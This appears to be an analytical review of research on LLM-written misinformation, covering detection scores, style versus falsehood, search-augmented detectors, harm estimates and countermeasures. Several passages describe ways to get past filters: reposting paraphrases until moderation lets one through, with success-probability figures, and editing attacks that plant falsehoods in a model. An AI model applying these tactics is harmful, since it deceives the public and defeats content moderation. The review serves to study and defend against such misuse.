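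In Chen and Shu's test, GPT-3.5 caught only 10% of ChatGPT's rewritten Politifact stories when asked for a verdict alone. Here, a later version reached an AUC of 81% on the rewritten stories. It could often rank a false story below a true one, but a model that can do this may still call nearly everything factual when it must answer yes or no. A platform using such a model could have caught far more false stories by choosing a stricter cut-off, though it would also have had more false alarms.

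How much the AUCs can show about style depends on who wrote the true stories, which Chen and colleagues don't specify. Judging by the item counts and the released files, the true stories are probably the human-written originals. Chen and colleagues used 126 true stories with the rewritten items. For manipulation, they used three times as many, 378 true and 378 false, spread over three kinds of error. ChatGPT made the manipulated versions from true Politifact stories, and the files that Chen and Shu released include source texts.

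If so, every true story came from a person and every false one from ChatGPT, so the AUC doesn't distinguish between detecting falsehood and detecting machine authorship. It would understate a model's ability to judge facts if the model tended to rate polished machine prose as true, and overstate it if the model tended to rate such prose as false. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, which used Su and colleagues' stories with machine-written texts for both classes. The AUCs were 77% to 91% for the political stories and 64% to 82% for the celebrity ones. However, ChatGPT had paraphrased the true stories and invented the fake ones, which may have left other clues.

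These scores don't show whether machine-written stories are harder to detect, since Chen and colleagues give no AUC for the human-written false stories that the machine-written ones were based on. The scores probably also overstate how well the models detect false stories. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o was almost perfect on old claims from the fact-checking site Snopes but did worse on claims from around and after its training cut-off, which suggests that many of the old ones were in its training data.

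### A comparison with both kinds of tweet

The most useful later test is a small one from 2025, *Can LLMs identify the Disinformation they create?*, by Nichani, Siddiqui and colleagues. They applied Chen and Shu's paraphrase and rewriting prompts, with slight changes, to about 400 true and 400 false tweets about COVID-19, and checked by hand that rephrasing had not introduced errors. The detectors were Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small version of Llama 3, which also did the rephrasing.

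They report F1 scores for the false tweets. F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its "fake" verdicts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Gemini's F1 was 0.65 on the human-written tweets and between 0.37 and 0.54 on the rephrased ones. Llama 3's fell from 0.44 to between 0.19 and 0.32. Rewriting lowered the scores more than paraphrasing did for both detectors. These results agree with Chen and Shu's, and this test used newer models and included true items.

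The F1 scores can be taken further. Combined with the number of tweets that Gemini labelled fake, they imply roughly the following success and false-alarm rates, and from those the d′, the measure of how well a judge tells true from false:

| Tweets | False tweets caught | True tweets called false | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 50% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Paraphrased by Gemini | 33% | 2% | 1.6 |
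| Rewritten by Gemini | 23% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 | 38% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Rewritten by Llama 3 | 29% | 2% | 1.4 |

After Gemini rephrased the tweets, it caught less than half as many of the false ones, but it also stopped flagging true ones as false, and its ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives a d′, a measure of that ability, of about 0.7 for the human-written tweets and 0.7 to 1.0 for the rephrased ones. Both models seem to have become more likely to judge a tweet true, whether or not it was, once an LLM had rephrased it.

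This is rough, because some of the false-alarm rates are based on only a few tweets, and two small models judging short texts can't show whether the same holds for GPT-4 or for news articles. But the pattern is what one would expect if style changes how readily a detector labels a text as true rather than how well it can tell true texts from false ones. Nichani and colleagues interpret their results as a weakness in detecting rephrased disinformation. The success rate does show that weakness, but a stricter cut-off might fix much of it.

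### What search adds

None of the detectors discussed so far had access to search. On a harder test set that Chen and colleagues built from news published in March 2024, after the models' training had ended, the five models without search did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 49% to 54%. They also misjudged true news. GPT-4o gave low plausibility ratings to real reports about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign, presumably because its training data didn't include them.

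Chen and colleagues then ran a Google search on each headline and put five results into the prompt. The AUCs rose to between 69% and 87%, with GPT-4o's rising from 49% to 86%. People who could use Google judged 99% of a sample of 100 stories correctly, so the evidence was available, and the models were failing to find or use it.

Search also affected how much step-by-step reasoning helped. Without search, reasoning didn't help GPT-4o on these stories (the AUC was 48.6% without reasoning and 47.9% with it). With search results in the prompt, reasoning added about 1.5 points. This is a reason to be careful with the gains from reasoning in Chen and Shu's experiment, which didn't measure false alarms.

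Later detectors build search in from the start. In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues describe a small detector that retrieves passages to verify claims and trains against a model that inserts errors into real articles. But in *D-SECURE*, Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh (2026) warn that fact-checkers of this kind often treat a post as one broad claim and miss small changes within it. For the gardening article, a search might well confirm that gardening is good for people's mood without checking the reference to Dr. Stevens.

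## From harder to detect to more harmful: the argument, its reception and later work

Chen and Shu started by asking whether machine-written misinformation will do more harm than human-written misinformation, and then measured how often people and detectors miss it. Their argument from detection to harm has two steps. First, if readers miss the machine-written version of a story more often than the human-written one, and both versions mean the same, the machine-written version must have a more deceptive style. Second, if its style is more deceptive, it could do more harm.

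Chen and Shu's experiments address only the first step, and they support it only weakly. Some rewrites changed the meaning, and because the experiments included no true stories, there is no way to separate deception from a general trust in polished prose. Even if the first step holds, the second would need its own evidence, because harm also depends on how many people see a text, whether it changes their minds and what they then do.

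### A hedged claim and what became of it

In the introduction, Chen and Shu conclude cautiously that machine-written misinformation "can be" harder to detect, so it can have more deceptive styles and "potentially" cause more harm, "from a computational perspective". The "can be" claim is true if even one method lowers the detection success rate on one collection, as rewriting did for political stories. With "potentially", they leave open whether the harm ever happens.

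They keep most of these hedges when they discuss implications, but drop them in one sentence. There they write that malicious users can easily produce misinformation at scale, "which is more deceptive than human-written misinformation", and that this seriously threatens online safety and public trust. Their results don't support such a general claim. ChatGPT's paraphrases fooled the human readers hardly more often than the originals did, and its entertainment stories were no harder for GPT-4 to detect. They also write that malicious users "could be more inclined" to use LLMs to escape detection, but on the website that hosts *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, this becomes "are more likely".

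Press coverage went further. In *Are LLMs Outsmarting Humans in Crafting Persuasive Misinformation?*, published on a data-science site in February 2024, Singh (2024) wrote that LLMs "surpass human capabilities in crafting persuasive misinformation". Chen and Shu did not test whether LLMs write more persuasively than humans, because only ChatGPT was told to be convincing. They also did not measure persuasion, since readers labelled each story once and never reported what they had believed beforehand.

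The workshop prize is little evidence for or against the claim of harm. According to I Can't Believe It's Not Better's *Call for Papers* (2023), the Didactic Award goes to the best-explained and most pedagogical paper, and a separate award goes to the most surprising negative result.

In their ICLR slides, Chen and Shu call LLM-generated misinformation "one of the core challenges of AI Safety". It belongs to the field because AI safety deals with both people misusing models and models failing on their own, and the taxonomy includes both. Whether it is a *core* challenge depends on how much harm it does.

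### What a more deceptive style could add

Multiplying the number of people who see a false story by the share who believe it and the average damage per believer gives a rough estimate of its harm. In Chen and Shu's human test, which bears on the share who believe, readers accepted 59.3% of the human-written stories and 75.8% of the rewritten ones. With everything else equal, rewriting would therefore raise the harm by about 28%. The same calculation gives 33% for open-ended generation and 4% for paraphrase.

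Detectors affect the first factor. Suppose a platform removes every story that GPT-4 flags when asked only for a verdict. It would let through 51.4% of the human-written political stories and 65.2% of the rewritten ones. If GPT-4's misses were independent of the readers' misses, the share of stories that get past GPT-4 and convince a given reader would rise from about 30% for the human-written stories to 49% for the rewritten ones, an increase of 62%.

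That would matter, but audience size can vary by a factor of thousands. If the calmer version is 28% more likely to be believed but attracts 22% fewer readers, it convinces about the same number of people. Such a drop is quite possible, since a rant about mass graves is more exciting to share than a briefing note.

Volume probably matters more than style. Moffitt, in *Diminishing Damage in the Disinformation Age*, an article from Shu's university about his Homeland Security grant, attributes the added threat from generative AI to the "sheer volume it can produce". In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, the former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, describes people using volume to get past moderation by changing a post slightly, again and again, until some version gets through.

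This is paraphrase generation in practice, and it works even if no paraphrase is more convincing than the original. GPT-4 with reasoning caught 56.0% of ChatGPT's political paraphrases. If the detector judged each paraphrase independently, someone who posted five paraphrases of one story would have a 94% chance of getting at least one through. At the 62.6% detection rate for human-written stories, the chance would still be 90%. Both figures are too high because versions of one story tend to pass or fail together, but the number of attempts matters far more than the difference in style.

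Rieck, in *Misinformation Does Not Need Large Language Models*, doubts that supply is what limits misinformation. His evidence is his own impression from rating corrections on X. He reports that an immense amount of misinformation there comes from the same extremist and untrustworthy outlets, and that their audiences need few articles to confirm what they already believe. If he is right, a thousand extra articles would mostly reach people who were already convinced.

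### How common it is

The most detailed count comes from Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. They collected 82,076 misleading posts from X, dated January 2023 to January 2025, that had received a Community Note rated helpful. Users write these corrections, and X shows them once raters with diverse perspectives find them helpful. The researchers then used a language model to identify the posts whose notes mentioned AI-generated content, and found 6,024, or 7.3%.

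Most of these were pictures and videos. Only 12.6%, or about 760 posts, had no attached media. That is under 1% of the whole sample, and some of those posts linked to a fake image or video elsewhere. So the count includes very little of what Chen and Shu studied.

A count based on notes may also miss a lot of AI-generated misinformation. A note-writer can point to a six-fingered hand in an image, but a well-written false article has no obvious sign that a machine wrote it. If Chen and Shu are right, the most deceptive texts are also the least likely to receive a note. A count of *detected* misinformation therefore can't rule out a large undetected amount, though this isn't evidence that one exists.

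The findings on spread are more relevant to the argument that style makes misinformation more harmful. The language model rated 76.8% of the AI-generated posts as low in believability, compared with 61.5% of the other posts. Yet the AI-generated posts got about 16% more reposts and 12% more views after Drolsbach and colleagues controlled for topic, media type, account size and the believability ratings. Across the whole sample, the more believable posts received fewer likes and views than the least believable ones. These are correlations among posts that somebody had already flagged, but they do not support the idea that a more credible style attracts a larger audience.

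Agência Brasil (2026) reports that the number of fact-checks identifying AI-made falsehoods rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which pools the output of fact-checkers across Europe, tracks the share of their articles that deal with content made or altered with AI. It reported a record share in one brief (EDMO, 2025) and another record in a later brief (EDMO, 2026), for December, when the count was 252 of 1,605 articles. The share fell in May 2026 and then recovered to 15%, or 210 of 1,361 articles, according to EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026). EDMO says the recovery was probably due to a craze for AI-made "fan cams" of the football World Cup, often sexualised. These are a different problem from false news written in a calm style.

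Political advertising shows the steepest rise. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks U.S. political ads, found 220 AI-generated ads before the November 2026 midterms, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project says its estimate is almost certainly low. Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that Republican campaigns made the vast majority, and that the ads put Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Xinhua describes one that shows a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Some viewers will take such a scene for real footage and others for a crude cartoon, and the spending figures don't show how many viewers are in each group.

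### Whether it changes what people do

*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case that people overstate the danger. Many commentators had predicted an AI-driven catastrophe in the 2024 elections. Looking back at those elections, the essay concludes that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than generative AI did.

Its strongest evidence predates ChatGPT and concerns persuasion in general. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and barely affected their behaviour. If well-funded professional campaigns have so little effect, a false article written in a somewhat calmer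 style is unlikely to swing an election.

The essay also cites a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at telling true news from false and tended to err by disbelieving true news. Chen and Shu's ten readers instead believed most of the false stories they saw, even the human-written ones. The meta-analysis is the better guide to people in general, but it doesn't show how well they would judge machine-written rewrites.

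None of this transfers easily to other subjects. Most voters have been loyal to a party for years, while few people have a settled view on whether garlic water cures an infection. *Don't Panic Yet* accepts that people update quickly on plain facts from sources they trust, as when they learned that Queen Elizabeth II had died. A false article that passes for ordinary news benefits from that trust. Chen and Shu told their readers to judge from their own impressions of the text, so the test can't show how much a familiar or dubious source would matter.

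*AI and Elections*, from the American think tank R Street, grants that AI's effects in 2024 were far smaller than people had feared but warns that better tools could make 2026 different. Misinformation can also cause harm that doesn't show up in vote counts. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that conspiracy theories supported by AI are part of the cause. Such theories don't have to persuade many people to be dangerous, since one believer is enough to make a threat. Norden doesn't estimate how much AI contributes to the problem.

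The best evidence of harm from machine-written *text* concerns errors that chatbots make without anyone intending to deceive. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* cites a test before Scotland's election of May 2026 in which chatbots answered 34% of election questions wrongly, confusing candidates and misstating identification requirements. In an American survey that Xinhua cites, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. A voter who brings the wrong document because of such an error may lose their vote without having been persuaded of anything. In Chen and Shu's scheme, such errors are hallucinations, which their same-meaning comparison leaves out.

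False text can also do harm by misleading other machines. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* reports that machine-written misinformation cut the performance of question-answering systems that look up documents before replying by up to 87%. The features that persuaded people differed from those that misled the systems, so a test with human readers would not identify the texts that do this harm. Detectors that rely on search could also be misled, since they would look for evidence in the same polluted collection.

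### Countermeasures

Chen and Shu group their proposed defences by stage of a model's lifecycle: training, inference (when the model answers a request) and influence (when its text reaches the public).

| Stage | Proposed defence | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Remove false articles from the training data, and tie training to existing knowledge bases | Hallucinated news |
| Training | Alignment training, which uses human feedback to steer a model away from harmful answers | Harmful output in general |
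| Inference | Filter prompts, model the user's intent and block jailbreaks | Totally and partially arbitrary generation |
| Inference | Estimate the model's confidence, or have it retrieve documents first | Hallucinated news |
| Influence | Build better detectors and make the public more aware | Any method, in principle |

Chen and Shu expect the inference-stage defences to fail against most controllable generation. In paraphrase, rewriting and open-ended generation, a person supplies the falsehood and the request sounds innocent, so a prompt filter has nothing to flag. Retrieval doesn't help by default either, because the model is restating a claim it was given rather than generating a fact from its training. Information manipulation should be easier to stop, although ChatGPT rarely refused it.

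They instead want a way for the model to check facts while it answers. That might work for well-known false claims, but it would make every paraphrasing tool check facts, and people have honest reasons to restate false text. A teacher may want a plausible fake for a lesson on media literacy, and a journalist may want a conspiracy theory in plain words before rebutting it. Built-in fact-checking would also do nothing about models that people run on their own computers, where users can remove the check.

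Advising the public to look up specific claims seems safer than advising them to distrust a certain tone of voice, because distrusting a tone could make people disbelieve more news that is true.

### Beyond detection

In *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, their survey for *AI Magazine*, Chen and Shu look beyond detection and suggest that LLMs might also help fight misinformation, because they have broad knowledge and some ability to reason. Their ICLR slides draw on the survey to present two other tasks alongside detection.

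One is intervention, which covers what a platform or teacher does about false text. Examples are labels, corrections, removal, lower ranking in feeds, media literacy lessons and "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a false claim before they meet it. All of these except media literacy lessons and pre-bunking depend on detection, since a platform can't label a story that nobody has recognised as false.

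The other is attribution, or finding out who is behind a text. Investigators can use the text's style, the behaviour of the accounts that post it and the networks through which it spreads. The last two are attractive here because rewording a story doesn't change them. If forty new accounts post forty versions of one claim within an hour, the pattern is suspicious whatever the style of the posts.

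Style is a weaker clue once people use LLMs to hide authorship. Canyu Chen and Shu have both since worked on this problem. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024), listed on the project's website, proposes giving a model guidance about linguistic features to help it judge who wrote a text and explain its answer.

Their work on editing attacks places the danger in the model itself rather than the prompt, so prompt filters don't help. The same technique might also be used to correct a model's hallucinations. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, also on the website, tests this with a benchmark of real hallucinations and finds that editing methods may work far less well than their scores on earlier datasets suggest. They do worst on requirements such as keeping a correction stable and leaving unrelated facts unchanged.
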